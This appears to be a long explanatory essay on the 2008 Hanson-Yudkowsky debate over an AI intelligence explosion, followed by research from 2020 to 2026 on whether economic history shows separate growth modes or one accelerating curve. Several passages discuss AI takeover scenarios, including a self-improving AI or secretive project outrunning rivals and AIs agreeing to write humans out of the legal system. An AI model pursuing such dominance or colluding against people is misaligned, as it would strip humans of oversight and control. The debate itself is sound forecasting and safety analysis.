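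Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different contests. Humans outran chimpanzees as a whole species whose members learned from one another, so their lead is a good precedent for AIs as a group outrunning people but a poor one for a single AI outrunning the other AIs. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in December, when he wrote that it was much easier to argue against one AI outrunning the rest than against AIs as a group outrunning people. He feared that a group of AIs would agree to write humans out of the legal system. Hanson thought they would hesitate, because the same institutions would be keeping the peace among the AIs.

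Carl Shulman, one of the debate's guest authors, questioned whether secrets leak quickly even between people. Hanson had guessed that the first project to emulate a human brain could hardly be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. Shulman replied that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or years. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it was better at keeping its work from Nazi Germany. Hanson answered that he had only claimed that human projects leak to each other far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees.

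Secrets surely leak faster than genes, but chimpanzees have not caught up with humans in several million years, so secrets could leak vastly faster than genes and still leak too slowly. In an economy that doubles every month, a rival would have to catch up within weeks to limit the leader to a gain like the one in the industrial era.

### The test against fossils, writing and science

Hanson had tried in June to check Yudkowsky's theory against the record. In "Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted in their book, he sorted the innovations in the theory into three levels:

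1. The optimizer itself: natural selection, then human brains with culture, then an AI that can redesign itself.
2. Changes to the way an optimizer works: cells and sex for natural selection, writing and science for people.
3. Ordinary inventions that make other inventions easier.

Hanson took the theory to predict larger jumps in growth at the higher levels, but his data showed jumps of similar size when humans, farming and industry arrived. He thought people had probably started farming, with little help from writing, once they knew enough about managing plants and animals to live in one place. If so, the cause of a very large jump was at the lowest level.

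For the longer past, he used a list of five dramatic events in the fossil record. Yudkowsky went through the same events in November, in "Life's Story Continues":

| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Arguably changed how natural selection works, because all the genes in a cell share one fate |
| Threads of simple cells | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 1.8 | Unimportant |
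| Sexual reproduction | 1.1 | The clearest change in how natural selection works |
| Animals with many cells | 0.6 | Put many new designs within reach but left natural selection as it was |

Hanson counted perhaps two events at the second level and none at the first, which agrees with Yudkowsky's reading. Because the fossil record is poor, he concluded only that it did not strongly support the theory. Fossils could hardly have supported the first level, because natural selection began before there were cells, so no fossil can mark its beginning, and human culture is too recent to compare with changes that took hundreds of millions of years.

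The growth data are a better test for farming and industry than for the arrival of humans. For that first jump, Hanson compared the growth of human numbers with the growth of animal brains, two quantities with no common unit. He also admitted he knew too little about the first humans to comment on what caused the change.

Yudkowsky would have measured that jump differently. He had written in June that natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. A million years is about two billion times as long as a four-hour afternoon, so by this standard human minds sped up design by a factor of billions. Hanson's figure for the same transition is about 150. Yudkowsky's comparison is no more exact than Hanson's, because an organ and a computer program are different kinds of product,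 but it shows why he thought farming did not belong on the same list.

### What growth figures can miss

In "Observing Optimization", the 21 November post with the better-hunting wolves, Yudkowsky wrote that he would measure the speed of natural selection by how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. Population can mislead in human history too, since people who invent better weapons may end up with fewer neighbours. Output can also mislead about who gains. Yudkowsky recalled that the investors Warren Buffett and Charles Munger disliked hearing about better machinery in certain industries, because every competitor had to buy it and customers got all the savings.

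He added that biologists had also struggled to measure progress. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams questioned whether later species are more complex than earlier ones. The "simple" liver fluke, for example, passes through a series of forms in snails, on grass and in sheep, a far more complicated life cycle than a frog's. Yudkowsky expected sex to have sped up evolution, but he could not say whether it should have led to more species or fewer, because sex helps useful genes spread but also ties a population together. The theory therefore made no clear prediction about the fossil record.

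Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not tie his ideas to history, he needed other evidence for them. Without any, Hanson did not see why Yudkowsky should trust them much. Yudkowsky answered that it depended on which questions he used the theory to answer. Putting bounds on a doubling time would require a close fit to data, but he wanted to answer only easy questions, such as whether the curves of self-improvement would fall within the narrow range that allows a smooth, gradual takeoff.

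That question is hard to answer, because the width of the range and the position of the curves depend on quantities nobody had measured. Hanson's demand was reasonable, because Yudkowsky had shown that population and output are flawed measures but had not used a better one.

In "Life's Story Continues", he named three things that set the pace of improvement: how many good designs lie close to the present one, how many resources go into the search, and how efficiently the optimizer uses them. Adding resources need not speed up improvement proportionally. He guessed that natural selection in a small population speeds up with the logarithm of the number of individuals. If so, selection would be only 50% faster in a population of a million than in one of 10,000.

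Yudkowsky similarly doubted that a hundred times as many farmers had produced a hundred times as many ideas, especially before writing, although Kremer's model of population growth assumes this kind of proportion. He thought farming mattered because settled farmers traded regularly and needed records of their debts, which led to writing. He also suspected that one specialist who spends a lifetime on a problem achieves more than a hundred farmers who think about it occasionally.

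Hanson replied that by "farming" he meant whatever had caused growth to speed up about a hundredfold at that time. He thought specialisation was a more promising candidate than writing, but still a doubtful one.

Yudkowsky also denied that his theory ranked innovations by level as strictly as Hanson supposed. He said an ordinary invention could have a huge effect if it brought many others within reach, and growth could accelerate without any change to the optimizer. Changes to the optimizer were rare in the fossil record, he argued, because a change that would speed up evolution over a thousand generations still dies out unless it helps its carriers within the next few. Hanson agreed that an innovation's effect depends on much more than its level.

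This brought the two men's positions closer but made the test much weaker, because Yudkowsky allowed for large jumps at any level. He also held that nearly all past growth had come from optimizers that did not redesign themselves, so he was inferring the effects of self-redesign from a record with almost no examples of it.

### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Hanson did have a modern example of people trying to improve their own means of improvement. Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, proposed in a 1962 report to use computers to make people better at solving problems. He meant a whole way of working that combined human hunches and trial and error with better concepts, notation, methods and machines, rather than "isolated clever tricks" (quoted in slides by Nielsen, 2015). His team would build such tools and use them to build better ones.

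In 1968, Engelbart showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco his team's early results, which included linked text, email, video conferencing and the first computer mouse the public had seen. Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone else to carrying out the UberTool plan, though Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. Engelbart had understood earlier than almost anyone what the century's most powerful invention, the computer, could do, and a skilled team had worked with him for years.

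Engelbart's tools spread, but his team did not pull ahead. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small group of AIs should escape this limit if Engelbart had not.

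Yudkowsky found the comparison astonishing at first, but after reading part of the 1962 report, he saw why Hanson had chosen Engelbart. To explain why the feedback had been too weak, he borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes in a pile of uranium. For tools, k would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible.

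His example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, applied to its own code to make itself faster. Suppose it becomes 20% faster and uses the extra speed to find further gains, each k times as large as the last. If k is 0.2, the next gain is 4%, the one after that is 0.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. In general, when k is below 1, a first gain of g leads to a total of g / (1 − k), so the same 20% gain would lead to 200% if k were 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

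When a chain reaction's multiplication factor, k, is close to 1, a small difference in k can have a very large effect. Yudkowsky gave the example of the first nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. With k at 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have levelled off. He called the analogy with AI self-improvement inexact, because an AI cannot repeatedly make the same improvement to the same line of code.

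Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's k was far below 1 for two reasons. First, Engelbart had probably overestimated how much of people's thinking a computer could help with. The computer made it easier to move sentences around, but the writer still had to think of them. If Engelbart believed that struggling with a typewriter took ten times as much of a writer's effort as it did, an expected gain of 20% would turn out to be 2%. Second, most of the progress his team relied on came from outside. A group that makes 1% of the advances it uses and becomes 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%.

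Hanson doubted that the gains were so small. He asked whether Yudkowsky believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that the gain mattered only to the extent that it helped people make further improvements, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind without the mouse. Hanson also asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the design of minds. He pointed out that many inventions widen the range of things people can improve, but they have very rarely changed the growth rate.

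Hanson's and Yudkowsky's explanations of Engelbart's failure are more alike than this exchange suggests. Hanson's was that a team needs thousands of small improvements from others, and Yudkowsky's was that a large share of progress came from outside the team. Both imply that a small group cannot get far ahead while it depends on everyone else's work. Yudkowsky expected an AI to escape this limit by doing more and more of that work itself. Engelbart's team had no such AI, so its failure shows how strong the limit is for people but not whether an AI could overcome it.

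Yudkowsky himself brought up a closer test, a program called EURISKO. Douglas Lenat built it in the 1980s to find useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding and changing its other rules. It became champion at a space-combat game without having played a human before. Yudkowsky thought its feedback loop was more complete than any before it, yet it stopped finding improvements even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky blamed its lack of insight, meaning abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier. Hanson found Lenat's own explanation plausible. That explanation had led Lenat to spend the following years on Cyc, a huge store of everyday knowledge.

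Yudkowsky could therefore explain both failures, but only after the fact and by citing a different missing ingredient each time. Nobody had measured k for Engelbart's team or for EURISKO, or could say in advance what would raise an AI's k above 1. The cases do show that feedback alone is not enough for explosive growth, as Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed.

The wider history of computing also fits Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky acknowledged on 27 November. People had used computers to design better computers for decades, yet no company or country had turned an early lead into lasting dominance. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology might be different, because a factory that built things atom by atom could make its own parts and solar cells and so buy much less from others. But even a group that made all its own parts would need time to design weapons before it could take over, so a one-week lead might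 not be enough.

### The closing posts of December 2008

On 7 December, as he began to wrap up, Hanson wrote that historical trends gave people reason to watch for a transition within the next century. The transition would last several years and leave the whole world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky expected much faster growth in one place, and Hanson did not trust the mathematics behind it. He wrote that anyone can derive infinite growth by picking two things that speed each other up and ignoring everything else. In practice, dozens of factors grow together, many of them slow the others down, and the result is usually steady exponential growth with rare jumps.

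Hanson still mainly doubted that one project could do this alone. He imagined an AI project that found twenty deep insights, each of which doubled its system's power. Together they would multiply that power about a million times, which he thought was "nowhere near enough". He had seen no evidence that researchers or natural selection had ever found so many powerful ideas in quick succession.

In "What Core Argument?", posted three days later, Hanson guessed that a takeover would require about sixty doublings. He understood Yudkowsky to expect them within a week, which would mean the AI doubled every 2.8 hours, sixty times as fast as the fastest economy in Hanson's own forecast. He noted that Yudkowsky wanted to add the origins of life and of human minds to the comparable events, and asked why anyone should accept them.

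Even if one accepts these precedents, they were fast only compared with what came before. Early life took billions of years to produce animals, and human foragers needed more than 200,000 years to double their numbers. The precedents may be grounds for expecting a large jump, but not for expecting it on a timetable of weeks or years.

In his own summary on 8 December, Yudkowsky wrote that the world had "shattered" once with the first replicator and again with human intelligence, and that he could not believe it wouldn't shatter a third time, when minds might become far larger, faster and better designed. He complained that Hanson modelled future minds as cheaper copies of people and ignored their inner workings. Hanson replied that any model useful for forecasting the world economy has to leave out detail, and he again appealed to the specialists who had tested models of growth. Yudkowsky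 answered that those specialists had experience only with humans.

He did not reject statistics in principle. On 9 December he wrote that if he had seen what happened on a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would be talking about that instead. His list of positions two days later began with what a well-designed mind could do and the point at which an AI could keep improving itself, and it did not mention the growth record.

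The closest Yudkowsky came to using past growth as evidence was his comparison of brains. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees cannot do one person's intellectual work. He concluded that improvements to minds had not run into diminishing returns by the time evolution reached humans. He also expected plenty of room for improvement above the human level, because human thinking has so many visible flaws. He estimated that scientists spend so much effort on false leads and bad ideas that correcting this alone could make their thinking at least a thousand times faster. Hanson did not see how that followed, and wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

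## 2020 to 2022: separate growth modes against one accelerating curve

In 2008, Yudkowsky disputed what Hanson's growth record meant for AI but mostly did not challenge the record itself. Between 2020 and 2022, several researchers asked whether the record shows separate growth modes or a single curve, along which growth speeds up steadily as the world economy gets bigger. On the single-curve view, farming and industry are fluctuations in one long acceleration, which makes them much weaker precedents for a sudden new jump.

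### How little anyone knows about output before 1500

Almost everything in Hanson's record before 1800 comes from population estimates, because De Long inferred even his early incomes from population growth. De Long had warned that these estimates could all be wrong even though they agree closely. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry (2023) found that most authors adjust older estimates instead of making new ones, which probably explains the agreement. Kremer, Maddison and the HYDE database of past population and land use all draw on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on work from decades earlier, especially a 1948 book on medieval Britain. For the time before 10,000 BC, they reasoned partly from the population density of gorillas today. Newberry concluded that very few of the published series,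 if any, are independent.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, reviewed the same data at length in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020). He found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. De Long used the same figures, and Hanson used De Long's.

HYDE's own uncertainty estimates for its world population totals are 10% for 1800, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BC. Errors of that size can change the shape of the curve. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table changes only the figure for the year 1.

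| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 million (75% lower) | 2,900 years | 450 years |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 231 million (36% higher) | 1,700 years | 1,700 years |
| 298 million (75% higher) | 1,600 years | 2,900 years |

With Kremer's own figure, growth sped up during the farming era, as it would on a single accelerating curve. If the true population was about a third higher, growth was steady, as in Hanson's model. If it was higher still, growth slowed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, similarly noted in a reply to Garfinkel that the apparent speedup after the year 1 is sensitive to an error of a factor of 1.5, and that the real error could easily be much larger.

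The foraging era is even less certain, because Hanson had only two data points for it. Ege Erdil, a forecaster who defended the growth modes in 2022, allowed that the era might have begun only around 200,000 BC, making it a tenth as long as Hanson assumed. If 10,000 people were alive then, the population had to double every 22,000 years to reach 4 million by 10,000 BC, compared with every 224,000 years in Hanson's fit. The speedup from foraging to farming would then be about 24-fold instead of about 250-fold. If the next speedup were also 24-fold, the economy would double every three months, compared with every nine days if it were 250-fold.

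Roodman left out all data from before 10,000 BC. He explained in his article for Open Philanthropy that the earlier figures are especially conjectural, and that before people had language, a new technique such as the handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventors' descendants.

### Counting people by their radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists have evidence that does not depend on these guesses. Laboratories can estimate the age of charcoal, bone and other organic remains from their radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate. Larger populations leave more remains, so the number of dated samples from each century roughly shows how a population rose and fell. Because each date is uncertain, researchers add up the probability distributions of all the dates. They also correct for older remains having had longer to disappear.

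*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population there grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Published rates for Australia, North America as a whole and Europe were about the same, although the Europeans were farming or taking up farming at the time. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming had not raised the long-run growth rate, and suggested that the global climate or human biology had set it everywhere.

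They cross-checked the rate against world population estimates that do not rely on radiocarbon and give a similar rate. This check is weaker than it looks, because the estimates come from the compilers of HYDE, so they rest on the same chain of educated guesses that Newberry described.

If foragers and farmers grew at equal rates, Hanson's series would still show a large speedup, but farming would not be its cause. Hanson's fit gives foragers a doubling time of 224,000 years, averaged over two million years. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado grew about 130 times as fast. Farming, with a fitted doubling time of 909 years, grew less than twice as fast as they did, so nearly all of the speedup would have happened without it.

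But the faster growth cannot go back very far. Zahid and colleagues calculated that a population growing at 0.04% a year to reach a billion in 1800 would have been only a few people about 50,000 years ago. The actual population was certainly larger, so growth at this pace must have started later, or the ice age must have interrupted it.

Hanson could accept an earlier cause. He had told Yudkowsky that by "farming" he meant whatever had sped up growth at that time, and he later suggested that the speedup had begun around 100,000 years ago. But if a warmer and steadier climate caused it, the transition would not show an innovation speeding up the economy. It would then be a poor precedent for machine intelligence, and industry would be the only well-documented case left.

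### Why equal rates may hide a difference

Later researchers questioned what the radiocarbon rates measure. Officials and anthropologists have recorded foraging peoples growing by 1% to 3% a year. At such rates, a hundred people would have billions of descendants in less than 2,000 years, so the growth cannot have lasted. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, found booms and crashes in tax records of the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland from the 1550s onwards.

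Tallavaara and Jørgensen then tested whether radiocarbon dates could reveal such swings. They simulated a foraging population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it, and processed them as archaeologists do. The swings disappeared, and only the slow change in the average remained. They argued that a rate such as 0.04% therefore tracks how many people the land could support, and that forager populations can keep growing only as long as nature becomes more productive.

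This weakens the comparison with Hanson less than it might seem, because his modes are also long-run averages. It also suggests how equal growth rates could hide an important difference. As the climate improved after the ice age, foragers and farmers could increase at a similar pace, but only farmers could keep raising what the land produced once the climate stopped improving. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (2024) gives a similar account. It accepts that early farmers in the Fertile Crescent grew about as fast as foragers in western North America, but adds that farming's explosive potential is hard to detect until the middle of the present warm period, which began about 11,700 years ago.

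The precision of the 0.04% figure is also doubtful. Zahid and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the summed dates and reported an error of only 0.003 percentage points. In *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*, Crema and Shoda (2021) warned that simple regressions on summed dates fail to recover the true growth rate even in simulated data, where the researcher knows it. Such a regression treats every calendar year as a separate observation, however few samples archaeologists have dated. Zahid and colleagues estimated their error by resampling the data, which partly addresses this problem but not the distortions from converting radiocarbon ages into calendar years.

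However, *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) compares skeletons from 200 cemeteries, which indicate that births rose abruptly after people took up farming. In the Levant, estimated births per woman rose from 4.5 to 10. Zahid and colleagues addressed such evidence by calculating that, with death rates like those of modern foragers, a population grows by 0.04% a year if women average 4.11 births and twice as fast if they average 4.15. Growth could therefore have stayed slow after a rise to 10 births only if deaths rose almost as much.

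After farming arrived, deaths apparently lagged behind births for a few centuries. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014) inferred growth from the proportion of young people among the dead, which is higher in growing populations. Its results indicate no growth among Europe's last foragers, about 720 years of growth after farming arrived, and then nearly a thousand years of relative stability. In the central Mediterranean, population rose markedly when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked 600 years later, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023).

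Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024) described both patterns as established findings in *A model of long-term population growth*. Populations on nearly every continent grew roughly exponentially for long periods, whether or not they farmed, and many also grew faster for a time when they adopted farming. Both can be true if farming raised the number of people a region could support and growth then slowed again. A burst of growth that multiplies a population by five adds only 0.016% a year to its average growth over 10,000 years.

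None of this shows a permanent 250-fold jump in the growth rate when people began to farm. Even a genetic study that Newberry cites in favour of a farming transition found only a fivefold rise over earlier forager expansions. Other genetic work, cited by Zahid and colleagues, dates the expansion to before farming.

Comparing Wyoming with Europe also leaves out what happened where foragers and farmers lived side by side. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) models the two groups separately in Denmark, Japan and Iberia. In its simulations, foragers begin to suffer noticeably once there are one or two farmers for every ten foragers. So two groups that grow equally fast on separate continents could still fare very differently if they shared the same land.

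*Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years* (2025), a study of the Andes, notes that researchers have criticised the method almost as widely as they have used it, but that no other measure of past population is so readily available. Christiano did not trust it to track growth while people were changing how they lived and what objects they made, as happens when foragers become farmers. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the dates contain nothing useful for choosing between growth modes and a single curve.

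### The rival: one equation for all of history

The single-curve model fits in one line:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the world economy or population, s sets the overall pace, and B sets how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, each doubling of the economy multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes less time. For any B above 0, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows an economy whose first doubling takes 1,000 years.

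| B | Growth rate after each doubling | Length of second doubling | Curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 1,000 years | Never |
| 0.55 | 1.46 times as high | 683 years | After about 3,150 years |
| 1 | Twice as high | 500 years | After 2,000 years |

The curve that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to world population in 1960 has a B of about 1. Kremer's curve does too, and he explained this by the fact that more people have more ideas. He also tested the explanation without using the world total, by comparing societies that had long been cut off from one another. He found that those that started with more people had advanced faster, as they should have if the explanation was right.

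Estimates of B for output are lower. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* analyzes De Long's series without his allowance for new goods, and its results imply a B between 0.5 and 0.75. Roodman estimated about 0.55 for world product since 10,000 BC. At that value, an economy now growing by 3% a year would reach infinite output in about 60 years.

Garfinkel mainly tested whether B equals 1, and he found very little support for it. Roodman objected that the important question was whether B is above 0, since any positive value means acceleration. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population up to 1700, the plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both exponential growth and an acceleration almost as strong as Roodman's. He attached little weight to this result because the data were so bad, but it indicates that the case for acceleration depends heavily on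 the last three centuries.

Over a long enough period, Hanson's separate modes resemble a single accelerating curve. In his CES fit, world product grew about 480-fold during foraging, and the growth rate then rose about 250-fold. World product grew about 190-fold during farming, and the growth rate then rose 144-fold. A smooth curve would need a B of about 0.9 to produce the same changes. In both models, therefore, a much larger economy grows much faster. They differ on whether the growth rate rose throughout the farming era or stayed flat and then jumped, and the population figures are least useful for settling this question in that era.

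### Random shocks and the surprise of 1820

The earlier curves did not account for chance. A plague or an invention changes the size of the economy and therefore all later growth, so one early chance event can shift an economic takeoff by thousands of years. Roodman added such events to the equation using stochastic calculus, which economists also use to price stock options. His version produces a range of possible histories. In one of the twenty he plotted, the economy exploded before 3000 BC, while in others it had still not done so by AD 5000.

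This let Roodman test how unusual the Industrial Revolution was. He fitted the model to world product up to 1700 and ran it forward many times. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated results, so about one run in twenty came out higher. He later reported this as a p-value of about 0.1, the chance of a result at least that extreme, apparently counting unusually low outcomes as well as high ones.

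Taken alone, a p-value of 0.1 is weak evidence against the model. But output was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and in 1913, even though the data Roodman gave the model for those years included the fast growth of the preceding decades. If the model were right, three specified results in a row would all be this high with a probability of one in a thousand. The four results since 1990 were all low. Roodman concluded in his Open Philanthropy article that nineteenth-century growth had probably broken with the past, and he told Garfinkel that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

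This was a real concession to Hanson from Roodman, who had built the most careful version of the rival model. Roodman added that it would not make the future any less extreme. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and is a hundred times faster than the one before, each mode is also shorter. A mode in which the economy doubles every two weeks would soon give way to one in which it doubles every few hours, and then every few minutes or seconds. An endless series of growth modes therefore also reaches infinity at a finite date. Hanson avoided this conclusion only by expecting physical limits to stop growth first.

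### What it means for a curve to fit

Roodman's main complaint about Hanson's paper was that it did not specify what sort of errors to expect. Any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form, and Roodman remarked that one could fit the skyline of Manhattan to world history and attribute the differences to error. To show that one curve fits better than another, a researcher has to state how large the errors should be and whether one error should make the next more likely. The researcher can then calculate how probable the data are under each model. Roodman had found only one earlier paper on long-run growth, Kremer's, that did this properly.

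Hanson attributed most of his model's errors to rises and falls lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which make several neighbouring data points too high or too low together. His 54 points therefore contain much less information than 54 independent points would. His reported average errors do not account for this, so they cannot show how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other. Roodman's model has a stated error structure, which let him discover that it was partly wrong. But he admitted that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might be no more enlightening than an informal argument.

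Christiano objected to the eight adjustable values in Hanson's preferred fit. A model with many adjustable values can match many different histories, so matching the actual one is weaker evidence for it. Suppose, for illustration, that an eight-value model and a four-value model start out equally probable, and that each value could be any of ten equally likely numbers. The eight-value model then spreads its probability over 100 million possible curves, while the four-value model spreads it over only 10,000. For the best eight-value curve to end up more probable than the best four-value curve, it must make the data more than 10,000 times as probable.

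Christiano also doubted that people can recognise modes by eye. He had experimented with random processes that accelerate without any separate modes, and individual runs often looked like two exponentials spliced together. Plain exponentials also fit the period after 1500 very badly, though it has the best data. Hanson had addressed this by adding a fourth term in one version and the CES powers in the other. Christiano wanted to count these additions, among other things, against Hanson's model.

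Erdil thought the price could come down. He sketched a version of the growth-mode model with only five adjustable values:

- one for how many doublings a mode usually lasts
- two for how much faster each mode is than the last
- one for random variation from year to year
- one for how smooth the transitions are

These values describe modes in general, so another transition would not add more values. But there have been only two transitions from which to estimate most of them.

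One of Erdil's readers proposed testing the models by fitting each one, every hundred years, to the history so far, having it forecast the next century, and adding up the scores. Neither of them had run this test, but the reader guessed that Roodman's model would win, and Erdil thought it might. Erdil still would not have trusted the model to predict when growth would change abruptly, because such changes are too rare to affect the score much. The reader answered that a test restricted to abrupt changes would have at most one clear case, and that case would depend on guesses about early populations.

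### Garfinkel's doubts about both patterns

Garfinkel thought a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution was at least as consistent with the evidence as a long-standing acceleration, but he did not defend Hanson's exponentials as such. Growth before that change might have followed no simple pattern. Of the alternatives to a single curve, he found it most likely that growth in each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

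He expected different ceilings because people lived differently in each era. Foragers who move around cannot build up much property, and for most of their history their numbers may have depended mainly on human evolution and the climate. Farmers could clear land, breed better crops and keep draught animals, but nearly all their energy still came from plants and muscle. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. It would not be surprising if these economies had very different maximum growth rates.

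Christiano replied that the length of such a list counts against a sudden jump. If seven separate factors raise growth and each improves at its own time, growth rises smoothly. A jump requires them all to change together, and that needs an explanation. He found the case for a break much more plausible for farming, where grown food could overtake foraged food. Garfinkel answered that the industrial changes do seem to have come within the same few centuries, whatever the reason. Historians also link them in causal chains, for example arguing that trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal led to labour-saving machines.

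He was equally wary of reading a smooth acceleration into the centuries after 1500. Potatoes and maize reached Europe, Asia and Africa from the Americas then and probably caused much of the population growth. Their arrival could have been a single piece of luck, or it could have resulted from better ships, in which case it belongs to the long-run process that Kremer described.

### Two centuries of steady growth in rich countries

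Erdil's best evidence for separate modes was that income per person in the United States and Britain has grown at a roughly constant rate for about two centuries, though both economies became vastly larger in that time. Growth should be steady within a mode, whereas on an accelerating curve the rate should have risen severalfold. Erdil pointed out that if defenders of the curve call this steadiness a coincidence, their model should be considered less likely relative to one that needs no coincidence. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* supports him for the later part of the period, estimating that income per person in the leading economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

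World totals support Erdil only for about the last fifty years. In De Long's series without the allowance for new goods, world product grew by 2.0% a year in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Starting from that rate, a curve with a B of 0.55 gives annual growth of 5.7% for the 1960s, close to the 5.2% in the series, but nearly 11% for the late 1990s, when the series has 3.3%.

Kremer's theory offers an explanation for this failure. In the twentieth century, richer families began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people and more ideas. AI Impacts notes that machines able to replace human labour could change this, because their numbers would not depend on how many children people want. A supporter of the single curve can therefore expect machine intelligence to make growth much faster by restarting the old acceleration, while Hanson expects it to do so by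 starting a new mode.

British history before 1800 is harder for Erdil to explain. One of his readers cited estimates that Britain's total output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by about 2% a year from then to the early twentieth century. At 0.6%, an economy doubles in about 115 years, which is many times faster than in a typical farming society and many times slower than in an industrial one. Britain, where industry began, grew at this intermediate pace for three centuries. So the slow start in the world total cannot be only the result of industry reaching different countries at different times, which was Erdil's explanation. He accepted that the figures counted against his view and favoured a smoother model, and wrote that the picture was "less clear than I'd previously thought".

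### What the totals can decide

The data firmly rule out a constant growth rate through all of history. They also show at least one large acceleration, between about 1500 and the mid-twentieth century, which Roodman's random shocks do not easily explain. They do not show whether growth was speeding up during the 10,000 years before 1500. Better estimates of world population around the year 1 would help more than fitting another curve.

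Hanson's argument still works without clean exponentials if growth can rise by a large factor within a few doublings, and industry is a fair example of that. But his forecast loses its precision, because the jump to farming could have been 250-fold or 24-fold, or mostly an effect of the climate.

The single curve, like Hanson's modes, describes only the world total, so it doesn't show who gains. Christiano thought sudden changes in the total would usually come from a smaller group that had been growing faster than everyone else until it made up a large part of the whole. Early farmers, British manufacturers and a secretive AI project would all fit that description.

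Kremer assumed that everyone can use an idea as soon as it exists. If that holds for AI, no project can keep its lead for long. A good fit to the world total cannot confirm this assumption, because an economy in which ideas spread slowly between neighbours could produce much the same curve.

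## 2000 to 2026: the model's forecasts against actual growth

Growth since 2000 can be used to test Hanson's models without relying on guesses about ancient populations. Hanson fitted his two models in May 2000, so neither used any later data. A quarter of a century is short for a model that covers two million years, but it is long enough to check one prediction of the CES fit, that growth after 2000 would be faster than in the late twentieth century and still rising.

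### Growth since 2000 in the CES fit

The growth rate in the CES fit is an average of the farming term's 0.08% a year and the industry term's 11.0%, weighted by x^a and y^a. The two terms are equal in 2020, so the growth rate that year is halfway between the two rates, at 5.5%.

For the year 2000, the calculation has three steps:

1. The industry term gains on the farming term by about 10.9% a year. Twenty years before the two are equal, it is e^(−20 × 0.109), or about 0.11 times as large.
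2. Raised to the power 0.094, a ratio of 0.11 becomes 0.81. Industry's weight is therefore 0.81 / (1 + 0.81), or 45%.
3. The growth rate is 0.45 × 11.0% plus 0.55 × 0.08%, or 5.0% a year.

The same steps give 5.7% for 2026. These are continuous rates, like the g in the formula for doubling time. The year-on-year percentages that statisticians publish would be slightly higher, at 5.1% for 2000 and 5.9% for 2026. From 2000 to 2025, world product rises 3.8-fold in the CES fit. A steady 15-year doubling time, which the sum of exponentials had almost reached by 2000, gives a 3.2-fold rise.

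Actual growth was slower than either. According to yearly figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), world output has grown by an average of about 3.5% a year since 2000, a 2.4-fold rise by 2025. The IMF adjusts for price differences between countries, as Maddison did in the estimates behind Hanson's data, which gives poorer countries more weight. Statistics Times (2024) put the world economy in 2024 at about $195 trillion with this adjustment and $110 trillion at market exchange rates, which leave it out. At market exchange rates, output has only about doubled since 2000.

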